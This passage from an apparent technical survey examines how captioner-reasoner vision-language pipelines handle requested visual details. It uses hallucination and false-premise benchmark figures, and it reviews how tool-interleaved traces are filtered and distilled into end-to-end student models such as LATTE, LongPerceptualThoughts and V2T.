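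Wrong observations occur with or without requests. A close-up or a simpler question may correct one, but each extra reply can also add a new error. AC-RL's accuracy on MathVerse fell when the reasoner could ask for details, which would be an example if those figures were reliable.

### How errors add up

Suppose an answer needs five observations, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For ten observations, it is about 60%. To get all five right 95% of the time, the captioner would need to be about 99% reliable on each.

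Errors about the same photograph are rarely independent. Glare that hides one needle will often hide the other. When errors cluster, more questions have no errors at all than if the errors were independent. However the errors are related, the chance that all five observations are right is between 75% and 95%.

A fixed caption that states the same five details just as reliably has the same 77% chance of getting them all right. Requesting details adds risk when the reasoner asks for ones it doesn't need, or when each request depends on the previous reply. On the pipe with ten junctions, for example, misreading one valve makes every later observation useless, even if it is accurate.

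### Why asking the same captioner twice is a weak check

A second reply from the same captioner isn't independent of the first, because both come from the same model and the same pixels. So if each reply is wrong 5% of the time, we can't assume that both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time, as they would be if they were independent.

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, measured how well VLMs catch their own invented objects. They had each model caption a set of images, then showed it each image without the caption and asked "Is there a *X* in this image?" for each object it had mentioned. The models denied 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented and affirmed the rest. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones in its captions of 500 photographs, so 26% of the objects were invented. If a second question confirmed all the real objects and 38% to 56% of the invented ones,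 12% to 16% of the confirmed objects would still be invented.

The model's probability of "yes" is more informative than whether it answers "yes". It was higher for a real object than for an invented one 90% to 95% of the time. When Wang and Lai used this probability to reject about 20% of LLaVA's objects as it wrote, the number of invented objects fell from 431 to 210, but 76 real ones were also lost.

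That is a useful filter, but a text-only reasoner normally receives only the written reply, not the probabilities. Even if it received them, it would need a different cut-off for each captioner. To reject 35% of the objects, Wang and Lai had to set the cut-off at 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The check also worked slightly less well when the model received its earlier caption with the question, which gives some support to VISTA's practice of withholding the earlier exchange from the captioner. A different captioner, or a program that measures the needle's angle, would be a better check because it is less likely to make the same mistake.

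### Questions that contain a false assumption

VLMs are much worse at rejecting an absent object when the question takes it for granted. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, showed this with 258 photographs. For each, they chose an absent object that looks like something in the picture, such as a magazine where the photograph shows a newspaper. They then asked ten VLMs four kinds of question:

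| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the real object in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the look-alike in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is some other absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the look-alike? | 43.5% |

For the two "where" questions, an answer counted as correct if it rejected the question's assumption. An automatic judge graded the answers. A second judge from another developer gave a similar average of 42.4% for the last kind of question.

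Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the last kind of question, from 60.9% to 40.2% across five of the models tested with their reasoning modes switched on. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It concluded in its reasoning that the image contained no licence plate and considered which other signs the user might have mistaken for one, but still answered that the plate was on the right.

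More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved a look-alike that the same model had rejected when asked about it directly. The other scores make this almost inevitable. These models failed the "where" question about 60% of the time but the direct question only 19% of the time, so at least 41 of every 60 failures had to involve objects they could reject. Still, the gap suggests a simple precaution, which is to ask whether the dial has a red zone before asking where it starts. This takes an extra turn and will sometimes fail, since the models wrongly confirmed 22% of the look-alikes even when asked directly.

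False assumptions can also persist through a conversation. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs on ten-turn dialogues about 1,080 images. The first three questions described an object correctly, and the other seven repeated a single error, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected about 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% about its attributes, such as colour, and 15% about its location. The difference between object and attribute errors did not hold with other choices of wrong word, but the models still corrected location errors least often.

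Location errors matter for the gauges because the two differ mainly in which side they are on. Suppose the right-hand gauge has cracked glass, and the reasoner requests the reading of the cracked gauge on the left. The captioner finds the cracked gauge and returns "4.8 bar" without mentioning that it is on the right. The reasoner then records 4.8 bar for the left gauge, which is false even though the reply was true of the cracked one.

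Ma and colleagues don't count a missing correction as an error in itself. A person who calls a train a bus can usually still use an answer about the vehicle in view. A text-only reasoner needs the correction more because it can't look at the picture and notice the mix-up.

The captioner may also notice a problem and fail to report it. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed inputs, including questions that contradicted the picture or whose picture was missing or damaged. On average, the models explicitly pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases. The five models whose reasoning was available identified 47% of the flaws while reasoning but only 28% in their final responses. On average, a model left out of its response 46% of the flaws it had noted while reasoning.

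In a bridge, the reasoner usually receives only the captioner's final response. If the captioner is a reasoning VLM, any doubts in its reasoning about a request may never reach the reasoner. Instructing the captioner to report anything in the request that doesn't match the image might help, but these experiments did not test this.

### Do answers depend on the observations?

A reasoner can request a detail and then answer without using it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether this happens in the cropping models DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They replaced the crops in the models' reasoning traces with crops from the wrong part of the image, leaving the text unchanged. In a separate test, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks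 of high-resolution images.

| Change to the trace | DeepEyes, V* | DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | Pixel Reasoner, V* | Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong crops | −1.05 | +0.12 | −1.64 | −0.55 |
| Mistakes in the text | −13.09 | −9.00 | −8.20 | −3.16 |

Wrong crops caused no statistically significant changes, while all four changes caused by mistakes in the text were significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence. That may be too strong, because both models still had the whole image. Any text they wrote after a crop may also have stated what it showed, in which case the crop was replaced too late to matter. But the test shows that a crop's presence in the trace is poor evidence that the answer depends on the crop.

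Many of the crops could not have supported the answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the crops supported each model's answer, and also try to answer the question from the crops alone. On V*, DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 50.0% of cases, and GPT-4o answered correctly from them in 59.4%. The figures for Pixel Reasoner were 26.2% and 41.0%. On HR-Bench 8K, neither model reached 34% on either measure.

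They then trained a model with an extra reward for crops that contained enough to answer the question, with more reward for smaller crops. On V*, its crops were sufficient in 75.9% of cases, and replacing them with wrong ones lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points. However, better crops did not consistently make answers more accurate.

A text-only reasoner has no image to fall back on, so if it ignores a reply, it has to rely on earlier replies, the wording of the question or general knowledge. These can help a lot, as DeepSeek-R1's scores from the question text alone showed. A similar test for a bridge would replace the captioner's replies with replies about another picture. If the reasoner's answers hardly changed, it would be making little use of the replies.

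A VLM can also neglect an image in favour of text about it. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.19% on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination, but only 51.31% when it also received a caption it had written. On questions about details, the caption drew the model's attention away from a part of the image it could have read, even when the caption didn't mention the detail. Be My Eyes may have this weakness, because its captioner gives the final answer after a long conversation about the image.

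### Answers rescued and answers lost in Be My Eyes

The Be My Eyes experiments show both good and bad effects of working through a captioner. Huang and colleagues tested each MMMU Pro question in three settings: Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone with the image, GPT-4o alone with the image, and the two together, with GPT-4o receiving only text. They sorted the questions by which settings gave the right answer.

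More than half of the questions fell into the two largest groups, where all three settings were right or all three were wrong. In the third-largest group, the captioner failed on its own but the collaboration succeeded. In the fourth-largest, GPT-4o answered correctly with the image but incorrectly through the captioner. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures largely to errors in perception or communication.

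The overall scores give a minimum for each effect. The collaboration scored 49.9% and the captioner alone 39.8%, so the collaboration must have correctly answered at least 10.1% of the 1,730 questions, or about 175, that the captioner alone got wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.7% with the image, so it must have answered at least 6.8%, or about 118, correctly with the image but incorrectly through the captioner. The true numbers are higher if some questions went the other way. In a small share of cases, the collaboration contradicted an answer that both models had given on their own, sometimes correcting a mistake and sometimes introducing one.

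These figures don't show how much of either effect came from follow-up questions, because a good or bad first description would have the same result. Huang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the version limited to one reply. They also classify answers rather than individual details, so a rescued answer may still rest on something the captioner invented.

### Has anyone counted the invented details?

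Scoring a model's descriptions of an image separately from its answer tests the details more directly. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to alternate between reasoning and describing the image. A text-only model then tried to answer the question from these descriptions alone, and the descriptions earned a reward if it succeeded. When the VLM's own answer was wrong, training reduced the penalty on descriptions that had passed this test and increased it on those that had failed.

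The separate reward helped with fine detail. Without it, accuracy on V* was 79.7% instead of 86.6%, while accuracy on MathVista hardly changed. The researchers also had three people judge whether each of 979 sets of observations was enough to work out the known answer. The text-only model agreed with the majority in 86.3% of cases. Of the 339 sets that people considered insufficient, it judged 44 (13%) sufficient.

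But both the model and the people judged whether the text was sufficient, not whether it was true. Readings of 7.2 and 5.8 bar, for example, are enough to work out that the left gauge reads 1.4 bar higher, so they would pass even if they were false.

*Socratic Questioning* comes nearest to measuring how questions affect hallucination. A single VLM writes questions about an image, answers them, and then uses the answers to describe the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a 31.2% improvement in a hallucination score, with GPT-4 helping to judge the descriptions. However, the method also trains the VLM on examples written by GPT-4V, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone. The model that asks the questions also sees the image, which makes it a poor stand-in for a text-only reasoner. Even with questions, GPT-4V's detailed descriptions in the training examples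 still contained some hallucinations.

*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) counted hallucination mistakes in a model's written reasoning. Feeding features from an image encoder into the language model corrected 60.7% of them, while adding a caption improved performance by only 0.80%. The paper did not test a model that could request more visual details.

None of these studies uses the same captioner and text-only reasoner to compare how many unsupported details appear with a fixed caption and with follow-up questions. The claim that asking follow-up questions reduces hallucination in these systems therefore rests on accuracy results.

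A direct comparison would use the same images and questions to test a reasoner with a fixed caption and one that can request details. People would mark every visual detail in the reasoner's text as supported or unsupported by the image. The comparison would need to report both the number and the rate of unsupported details. If one of ten stated details is invented with a fixed caption, and two of thirty are invented with requests, the rate falls from 10% to about 7% but the number doubles. Which figure matters more depends on whether the invented details affect the answer or anything else the user relies on.

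### Can someone check the exchange?

Even if requesting details doesn't reduce hallucination, it could make hallucinations easier to find. A person with the photograph can check a specific claim like "the right needle is on the last mark before 5" in seconds. A program can help by drawing a detector's box on the image or sending a crop of the dial to a second captioner. Errors are harder to check for when a VLM writes only an answer.

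Such checks could make a large difference. In the earlier calculation, five observations at 95% reliability were all right 77% of the time. If a checker corrects four of every five errors and leaves correct observations alone, each observation becomes 99% reliable and all five are right 95% of the time. If it corrects only half the errors, all five are right 88% of the time. The VLMs in CLOSE denied roughly half of their invented objects when asked about them separately, so a checker that reuses the captioner may correct no more than half the errors.

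A person can check a fixed caption in the same way, since it is also text. Requests make checking easier because the person can start with the requested details instead of going through a long description. But a transcript doesn't show everything that influenced the answer. The reasoner may not have used the observations that the person verified, or may have relied on an assumption it didn't state.

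Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning tied to visible evidence is valuable in high-stakes uses even when it doesn't raise accuracy, because people need to inspect that evidence. This seems right for a gauge on a pressurised pipe, where an engineer can compare the reported reading with the dial before acting on it. But the observations must also come from a captioner or tool that processed the image, which is no longer certain if a student model trained on such exchanges learns to write the observations itself.

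## How are these exchanges turned into training traces?

Developers can train a single VLM to imitate a whole pipeline by recording the pipeline's runs and using the good ones as training examples. In each recording, called a *tool-interleaved trace*, thoughts alternate with requests and replies. The pipeline is the teacher, and the VLM, which receives the image directly, is the *end-to-end student*.

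### From a recorded run to a training example

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LATTE*, built a set of 293,105 such traces. Their teacher, GPT-4o, had the images as well as the tools, so it was not a text-only reasoner. A pipeline with a text-only reasoner would go through the same stages:

1. Choose questions that have known answers and need the image. Be My Eyes dropped questions that GPT-4o could answer from the text alone. Ma and colleagues took theirs from 31 existing datasets and told GPT-4o to skip the tools when they would not help.
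2. Run the teacher. GPT-4o could call 15 tools, including a text reader, object detectors, depth estimators, a crop and a calculator.
3. Compare the final answer with the known one, and reject the run if they differ.
4. Check the tool calls. Ma and colleagues rejected any run containing a step with malformed syntax.
5. Write the surviving runs in one fixed format, each beside its question and image.

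In the published data mixtures, 36% of about 815,000 questions produced a usable trace with tools. GPT-4o solved another 35% by reasoning without tools, and the remaining 29% failed one of the checks. Ma and colleagues kept these failed questions only with their known answers.

Stage 4 involves a choice. Suppose the teacher requests a crop outside the photograph, receives an error message and corrects the coordinates. Deleting the failed call leaves a cleaner example, but a student that trains only on clean runs never practises recovering from an error. Keeping the call teaches recovery and also, to some extent, the mistake. (Training can avoid this by leaving the failed call in the trace but not rewarding the student for reproducing it.)

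Rejecting malformed calls still leaves calls that run properly but return nothing useful. A student model trained on LATTE's traces was asked how many yellow stars were on a bridge, and its first call returned a list of objects in the photograph that included no stars. It then used a detector to search for "star", found two and answered correctly.

### What a correct answer lets through

Checking final answers removes some bad reasoning but not all of it. Let f be the share of runs in which the teacher never obtained the detail it needed, c the chance that such a run ends in the right answer anyway, and v the same chance for a sound run. Among the runs that pass, the share with missing evidence is

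fc / (fc + (1 − f)v).

With four answer options, a blind guess gives c = 0.25. If f is 0.4 and v is 0.95, about 15% of the surviving traces rest on a guess. If the teacher instead gets three attempts at each question and the developer keeps one successful attempt, blind guessing succeeds on 58% of the questions where the detail is missing, and the share of guesses in the final set rises to 28%.

Weak reasoning can also pass the filter without any guessing. In one of LATTE's showcased outputs, the student was asked whether a boy could reach the highest book on a shelf. It had a detector draw boxes around the boy and the shelf, noted that the top of the boy's box was lower, and correctly concluded that he couldn't reach it. But two boxes on a flat picture aren't enough to tell, because the answer also depends on how far the boy and the shelf are from the camera and how far he can stretch. A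 teacher's run with the same reasoning and answer would have passed the filter.

### Why the loss leaves out the observations

In LATTE, a trace T is a sequence of steps, and each step has a thought t, an action a and an observation o:

T = (S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ), where Sᵢ = (tᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ).

For the two gauges, the first thought might be that the answer depends on the needle positions. The action is a call to a program that measures them, and the observation is the pair of angles it returns, 167.4° and 129.6°. The next thought converts the angles to 6.2 and 4.8 bar and subtracts. The last action submits the answer, 1.4 bar.

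Supervised training normally raises the probability of every token in an example. Ma and colleagues apply the training loss only to thoughts and actions. They state this rule in words, and its usual form as an equation is

L(θ) = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | I, Q, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the trace, I is the image, Q is the question and θ stands for the student's parameters. The mask mⱼ is 1 for tokens in a thought or an action and 0 for tokens in an observation. The student therefore isn't trained to produce an observation, such as an angle of 129.6°. The observations stay in the context, though, so it still learns to work out 4.8 bar from that angle.

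When the student is in use, the tool supplies that angle. Training the student to predict it would reward guessing a measurement that hasn't been made, and the student might then keep writing after a tool call and invent the reply. Long observations would also dominate the loss. If a text reader returns 400 tokens from a label, and the surrounding thoughts and calls total 60, then 87% of the tokens in an unmasked loss would be copied label text.

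However, masking may keep the student from learning to read the dial, since it has the photograph and could have practiced predicting the angles from it. This matters little for LATTE, whose student keeps calling the tools. A student that will have no tools needs the information in a form it can learn to write, such as the tool's results reworded as its own thoughts. Ma and colleagues did not compare masked with unmasked training.

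### How much do LATTE's traces add?

Ma and colleagues trained several VLMs on the 293,105 traces and compared each with a copy trained on direct answers to the same questions. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, three that test perception and three that also require reasoning. The last column leaves out MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions.

| Starting model | Direct answers | Tool traces | Gain | Gain without MM-Vet |
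|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-8B with CLIP encoder, pretrained | 41.6% | 46.7% | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Mantis-8B with SigLIP encoder, pretrained | 42.1% | 47.2% | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Mantis-8B with SigLIP encoder, instruction-tuned | 43.1% | 48.2% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.5% | 53.8% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The traces helped every model, but much of the benefit came from one benchmark, MM-Vet. The instruction-tuned Mantis model's score on MM-Vet rose from 29.7% to 50.0%, which accounted for two-thirds of its total gain.

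Part of the gain also came from a much stronger model, because LATTE's default text reader is a GPT model prompted to read the text in the image. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with EasyOCR, an ordinary open text reader, the average fell from 47.8% to 45.7%, a drop equal to nearly half of the student's lead over direct answers.

The traces are also short, averaging 2.3 turns. In the published examples the last turn only submits the answer, so a typical trace has one observation, or occasionally two. The traces therefore provide little practice in using one reply to decide what to request next.

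Other tests varied the training data:

- Traces written by a program scored an average of 27.2%, compared with 42.0% for direct answers and 47.2% for GPT-4o's traces. The program filled in fixed templates from human annotations of the images. Ma and colleagues blame the rigid wording of the thoughts, though the program's questions were also far less varied than those in the 31 datasets.
- Adding the questions that GPT-4o had solved without tools nearly doubled the data but cut the gain over direct answers to 2.6 points.
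- When the mixture also included direct answers, students answered directly about 70% of the time and fell back on their own weaker perception.

Ma and colleagues also report that using only the datasets on which tools had proved useful worked better than using all of them. But the students trained on traces scored about the same either way, 41.2% with the selected datasets and 41.4% with all of them. Their gain over the direct-answer model rose from −1.4 points to +1.4 because the direct-answer model got worse.

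On MM-Vet, half of the trained student's errors came after it had called a tool, found the result irrelevant and relied on its own reading of the image. Only 7% came from a wrong tool result. Adding more varied tools, and questions that require them, would probably help more than making the tools more accurate.

### Traces extended from a caption

A developer can also produce long traces without any requests. *LongPerceptualThoughts* (Liao, Elflein and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 photographs with detailed human-written descriptions.

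1. GPT-4o-mini turned each description into multiple-choice questions, 4,590 in all.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM that would later be the student, received the photograph and a question and wrote a short rationale and an answer.
3. A text-only reasoner, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, received the description and the question. The researchers placed the VLM's rationale at the start of the reasoner's own thinking, added a cue such as "Wait," and let it continue to a new answer.
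4. They kept rationales and extended traces that ended correctly, including extended traces whose first half had reached a wrong answer.
5. They removed traces containing words such as "description", "mentioned" or "says", which would reveal that the reasoner was working from text.

The student then trained on the photograph, the question and the trace, and never received the description. Because the trace starts from the student's own rationale, it stays close to how the student already writes. This closeness seems to matter, because Liao and colleagues found that training on caption-based traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written from scratch lowered the same VLM's average on five benchmarks from 58.5% to 42.3%. Formatting probably explains some of that drop. The model scored 0.5% on one multiple-choice benchmark, which is far worse than guessing and suggests the grading program couldn't parse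 its answers.

Training on the 30,295 extended and short traces raised the average to 59.9%. The traces that recover from a wrong start may have limited the gain, since supervised training on them also makes the wrong start more likely. Liao and colleagues suspected something similar and added a round of training on pairs of responses, teaching the student to prefer a corrected trace to the uncorrected one. This raised the average to 61.9%.

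Most of the improvement was on V\*, where the score rose from 48.5% to 60.3%. Just prompting the original VLM to think before answering raised the score to 55.1%, more than half of the gain. The starting score is much lower than the 71% to 79% that other researchers report for this VLM. Liao and colleagues shrank every image to 512 pixels on its longer side, which must have blurred many of the small objects in V\*'s photographs.

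### Do the longer traces help?

*Long Grounded Thoughts* (Acuna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled this method up to more than a million questions. With descriptions alone, the model that wrote the questions kept returning to the most prominent objects, so an object detector also gave it objects' names and positions. About a quarter of the data came from merging up to five easy questions about an image into a harder one. The original VLM answered only 3.3% of these merged questions correctly on all eight attempts, compared with 36.7% of the questions in LongPerceptualThoughts.

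At this scale, the reasoner often wrote phrases like "the image description says". The researchers blocked such phrases during generation instead of discarding the traces afterwards. They also had another language model check that the end of each trace supported the known answer. This check could catch traces that contradicted their own conclusions, but it used only text and could not verify the visual details.

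On 750,000 of the simpler questions, they compared three kinds of training for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Version | CV-Bench | V\* |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | 74.0% | 48.5% |
| Original VLM, prompted to think | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| Trained on direct answers | 78.7% | 58.3% |
| Trained on short rationales | 71.4% | 54.0% |
| Trained on extended traces | 81.3% | 59.7% |

Training on short rationales did worse than training on direct answers, and on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, it did worse than no training. Acuna and colleagues conclude that only the extended traces give consistent gains, but their figures show that training on direct answers also raised scores, by 4.7 points on CV-Bench and 9.8 on V\*. The extended traces raised them by 7.3 and 11.2 points, and the difference on V\* is about three questions.

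The extended traces are still the best of the three, but this experiment can't show why. They contain more checking and backtracking than the short ones, as well as details from the human-written descriptions, which the VLM may have missed when it wrote its short rationale. Either difference could explain the gain.

### A second look that never happened

When the text reasoner writes "let me look at the right gauge again", it has no gauge to look at. At most it rereads the description. This is *superficial self-reflection*: wording that reports a check when no check took place. An interactive trace records an actual second observation. For the gauges, the two kinds of trace might differ like this:

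| Part of the trace | Extended from a caption | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| First thought | "Both needles are near 6, so the readings are equal." | "Both needles are near 6, but the right dial is too small to be sure." |
| Second look | "Wait, let me look at the right gauge again." | A call for a crop of the right dial |
| New evidence | None from the image. The description gives 4.8 bar. | An enlarged dial, with the needle on the last mark before 5 |
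| Correction | "Actually, it reads 4.8 bar." | "It reads 4.8 bar." |

The correction is true in both cases, but in the caption version the student must learn to write it from a photograph that may not show the difference. In the earlier example, the photograph was 4,000 pixels wide and each dial was 200 pixels across. Liao and colleagues and Acuna and colleagues both limited training images to 512 by 512 pixels, which would shrink the dial to about 26 pixels across and leave its marks about one pixel apart. The people who wrote the descriptions presumably had larger versions. Where the student's image doesn't show the detail, training on the correction teaches the student to state things it has no evidence for.

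The student model has the image in its input throughout, so when it writes "let me look again", it can use a part of the image that it neglected earlier. Acuna and colleagues show their trained model answering a question about which side of a dog a wristband is on. The model first writes that there is no dog. It then writes that the question mentions one and that it will re-examine the image, and it identifies a small dog on a paddleboard.

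The dog is really there, so the model may have seen it on the second look, but it could also have inferred the dog from the question. Similarly, in another example, the model denies that there is an SUV, then reports a silver one after being asked for its colour. Each training question comes with a correct option, so a student that accepts the question's premise is nearly always right. If a question wrongly assumed there was a dog, the same habit would lead the student to invent one, and VLMs already accept false assumptions too readily. Repeating the test with questions about absent objects would show whether the model is checking the image or just accepting the premise.

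Even when a model receives real image crops, it may not use them to check its reasoning. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner often gave the same answers when researchers replaced their crops with wrong ones. But if a trace records the crop, a developer can at least run that test and discard traces whose crops don't support the next reasoning step.

### Adding checked coordinates to the reasoning

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues link the words of a trace to places in the image. They are mainly concerned that a trace can seem to be based on the image even when the model could have answered without the image.

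The process started with 24,645 questions on counting and spatial relations. One VLM wrote a reasoning trace for each question, and another tried the ones that the first got wrong. From each correct trace, a language model extracted the objects that the reasoning depended on, with enough context to tell similar ones apart, such as "red car" and "near the entrance". The SAM3 controller described earlier then tried to locate each object. Objects that it could not locate, even after retries with stronger VLMs, got no coordinates.

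The language model that had extracted the objects then marked where each one appeared in the trace. A program filled in the coordinates afterwards, and the model never received them. This produced 19,909 traces with an average of 5.4 marked references each. One version of the traces uses boxes and the other uses single points.

The student runs without a detector, so it has to learn to write the coordinates itself. For the gauges, its trace would give a box for each dial, which would rule out confusing left with right. But the box would not verify the reading, since a trace could locate the right-hand gauge correctly and still misread it as 8.4 bar. The pipeline adds the coordinates after the reasoning is finished, so they show where an object is but not that the teacher relied on it.

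Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B on these traces and then used reinforcement learning. With boxes, its score rose from 49.1% to 59.9% on EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations that was not a source of training questions. A version trained on the same traces without coordinates scored 20.5%, but its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, so the comparison greatly exaggerates what coordinates add. A fairer test compares two versions with boxes, one of which was also rewarded for placing them accurately. The reward added between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points on each of the six benchmarks. With points instead of boxes, the reward made no consistent difference.

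### Queried traces against fixed-caption traces

The cleanest test would train the same student twice on the same questions, once with traces in which the reasoner had a fixed caption and once with traces in which it could make requests. None of these four papers includes it. The nearest is a comparison in LATTE, in which Ma and colleagues trained the same VLM on 98,000 examples of each kind:

| Training data | Perception | Perception and reasoning | Average |
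|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 44.9% | 32.8% | 38.9% |
| LLaVA-CoT traces | 40.2% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| LATTE traces rewritten as plain reasoning | 45.1% | 35.7% | 40.4% |
| LATTE traces with tool calls | 47.5% | 43.0% | 45.2% |

In a LLaVA-CoT trace, GPT-4o writes one caption and then reasons to an answer, so the trace resembles a fixed-caption trace. Students trained on these traces lost 4.7 points on perception, while those trained on LATTE's traces gained 2.6. But GPT-4o had the image throughout, the two sets use different questions, and only LATTE's student could call tools during the test. The student trained on the rewritten traces also had no tools. This removes only the last difference, and LATTE's lead in the average disappears.

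A fair experiment would also have to control for which questions pass the filter. A reasoner that can make requests will probably solve more questions, and harder ones, so its student would train on a different set even if both pipelines began with the same questions. Training both students only on the questions that both pipelines solved would isolate the effect of the traces. To find out which pipeline produces more useful training data overall, each student would instead train on everything its own pipeline solved.

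## Does a student trained on the traces still see well without the tools?

LATTE's student keeps its tools, so it can still request a crop when the whole photograph isn't clear enough. A tool-free student receives the photograph once and answers from that. The main advantage of removing the tools is speed. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (Yang, Naharas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tool-using models such as DeepEyes cost about 45 times as much to run as a VLM that only writes text. However, a tool-free student has to get from the photograph whatever its teacher got from a tool.

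### The detail has to be in the student's image

Suppose a teacher receives a crop of a photograph and writes in its trace, "The crop shows the right needle on the last mark before 5." A student that trains on this trace without tools has to produce the same sentence from the whole photograph.

If the student receives the earlier photograph of the gauges at 1,280 pixels wide, the marks on the dials are about 3 pixels apart. The detail is small but present, so training can teach the student where to look for it. At 512 pixels, the marks are only about one pixel apart. Suppose the student can then narrow each needle's position only to five neighbouring marks, all equally likely. Training still raises the probability of the sentence in the trace, so the student learns to name one of the five as confidently as the teacher did.

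This student would read both gauges correctly 4% of the time. But it would get the difference between them right 20% of the time, because the difference is also right when both readings are wrong by the same amount. Four-fifths of its right answers would therefore come from two wrong readings.

Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, use a similar distinction to decide which tools training can replace. A web search brings in new information, so a model can't learn to do without it. A crop normally shows only what the image already contains, but it adds information if the system shrank the image before the model received it. They also list object detection and depth estimation as replaceable if the model has enough capacity, but their experiments cover only zooming. A depth estimator's output comes from the image too, but the student would have to learn the estimator's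 whole calculation, which seems much harder than learning where to look.

### Program runs rewritten as prose

An early tool-free student came from the kind of program that ViperGPT writes. Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, produced its training data in four steps:

1. A language model, PaLM-2, wrote five candidate programs for each question.
2. ViperGPT's software ran the programs, which could call an object detector, a depth estimator, a VLM for simple visual questions and PaLM-2 for general knowledge. It recorded every call and result.
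3. The researchers kept one program whose answer matched the known one.
4. PaLM-2 rewrote the record of that run as an explanation in ordinary prose, including any box coordinates from the detector.

The student, a 55-billion-parameter VLM called PaLI-X, then trained to give a short answer under one instruction and the explanation under another. When no program had passed, it trained on the known answer alone.

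This student scored 64.9% on GQA, a set of questions that combine several facts about a scene, while a copy trained on the same images and questions without the explanations scored 63.3%. On the harder part of TallyQA, a counting test, the explanations raised the score from 75.4% to 76.6%. The average gain over ten scores was 0.7 points, and 0.5 for a smaller VLM with 5 billion parameters. On POPE, which tests hallucination directly by asking whether objects are present, PaLI-X fell from 88.9% to 88.8%.

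Human ratings showed a much larger difference. Three people checked both models' answers to 600 questions, judging whether every step of each explanation was true. Among answers with an explanation, 87.2% of the student's were entirely factual, compared with about 73% of the copy's. The student's final answers were also correct more often, by 16.7 percentage points.

This is one of the few direct checks on whether the details a tool-free student states are true, and about one explanation in eight still contained a false step. But it doesn't show that the tools caused the improvement. The copy had learned to write long answers from other data, so only the student had practised explaining answers to these kinds of questions. A third model, trained on explanations that PaLM-2 had written from captions, would have separated the effect of the tools from that of practice.

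The student also did better than the programs on all four datasets where Hu and colleagues compared them. They credit the filter, because the student learned only from programs that had reached the known answer. The comparison with the answer-trained copy suggests that the student also did better because PaLI-X was already good at these questions.

The test on Hateful Memes, a content-moderation dataset, is closer to the pipelines in which a text-only reasoner receives a fixed caption. The program had PaLI-X describe the meme and a text reader copy its words, then asked PaLM-2 whether the meme was hateful. It scored 69.7%, compared with 61.4% for a student that had not trained on memes. After training on the program's runs, without using labels to filter them, the student scored 69.5%, roughly matching the program and beating an older model that had learned from labels. In one example, the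 student also described people in the picture whom the program's caption had left out.

### Teaching the student where to look

To develop their method, V2T, Yang and colleagues first trained a teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on traces in which many steps come with an extra image, such as a crop or a redrawn diagram. They then trained a student that receives only the original image. At each token of the written trace, the student learns to give a high probability to the correct token and to match the teacher's probabilities for all the alternatives.

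An additional term deals with where the student looks. VLM's *attention* is the set of weights that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next token. When a crop appears in a trace, the researchers take the teacher's attention to the crop, project it onto the matching region of the original image and train the student's attention to resemble the result. The full loss is

L = L(text) + λ L(teacher's probabilities) + β L(attention),

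with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5. An optional last stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and can also reward attention to the right region.

The ten tests in the average below cover high-resolution images, spatial relations and hallucination.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HR-Bench 8K | V* | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.1% | 75.9% | 57.8% |
| Trained on the text of the traces | 47.3% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
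| Teacher, without its extra images | 47.1% | 62.8% | 54.9% |
| Student, no attention training | 49.6% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Student with attention training | 64.5% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| Same student, then rewards for answers | 71.4% | 84.3% | 62.0% |
| Same student, then rewards for answers and attention | 71.3% | 82.2% | 63.4% |

Without attention training, the student did slightly worse than its base model. Attention training raised the average score by 4.7 points and the HR-Bench 8K score by 14.9. Most of the HR-Bench 8K gain made up for a drop caused by the rest of the training, so the finished student scored only 0.4 points above the base model on that test.

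The result also depends on the exact settings. Yang and colleagues tried four combinations of λ and β. One gave the 61.8%, and the other three gave 56.2%, 56.7% and 56.5%, all below the untrained model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 61.8% could reflect a real optimum or luck, and repeated runs would show which.

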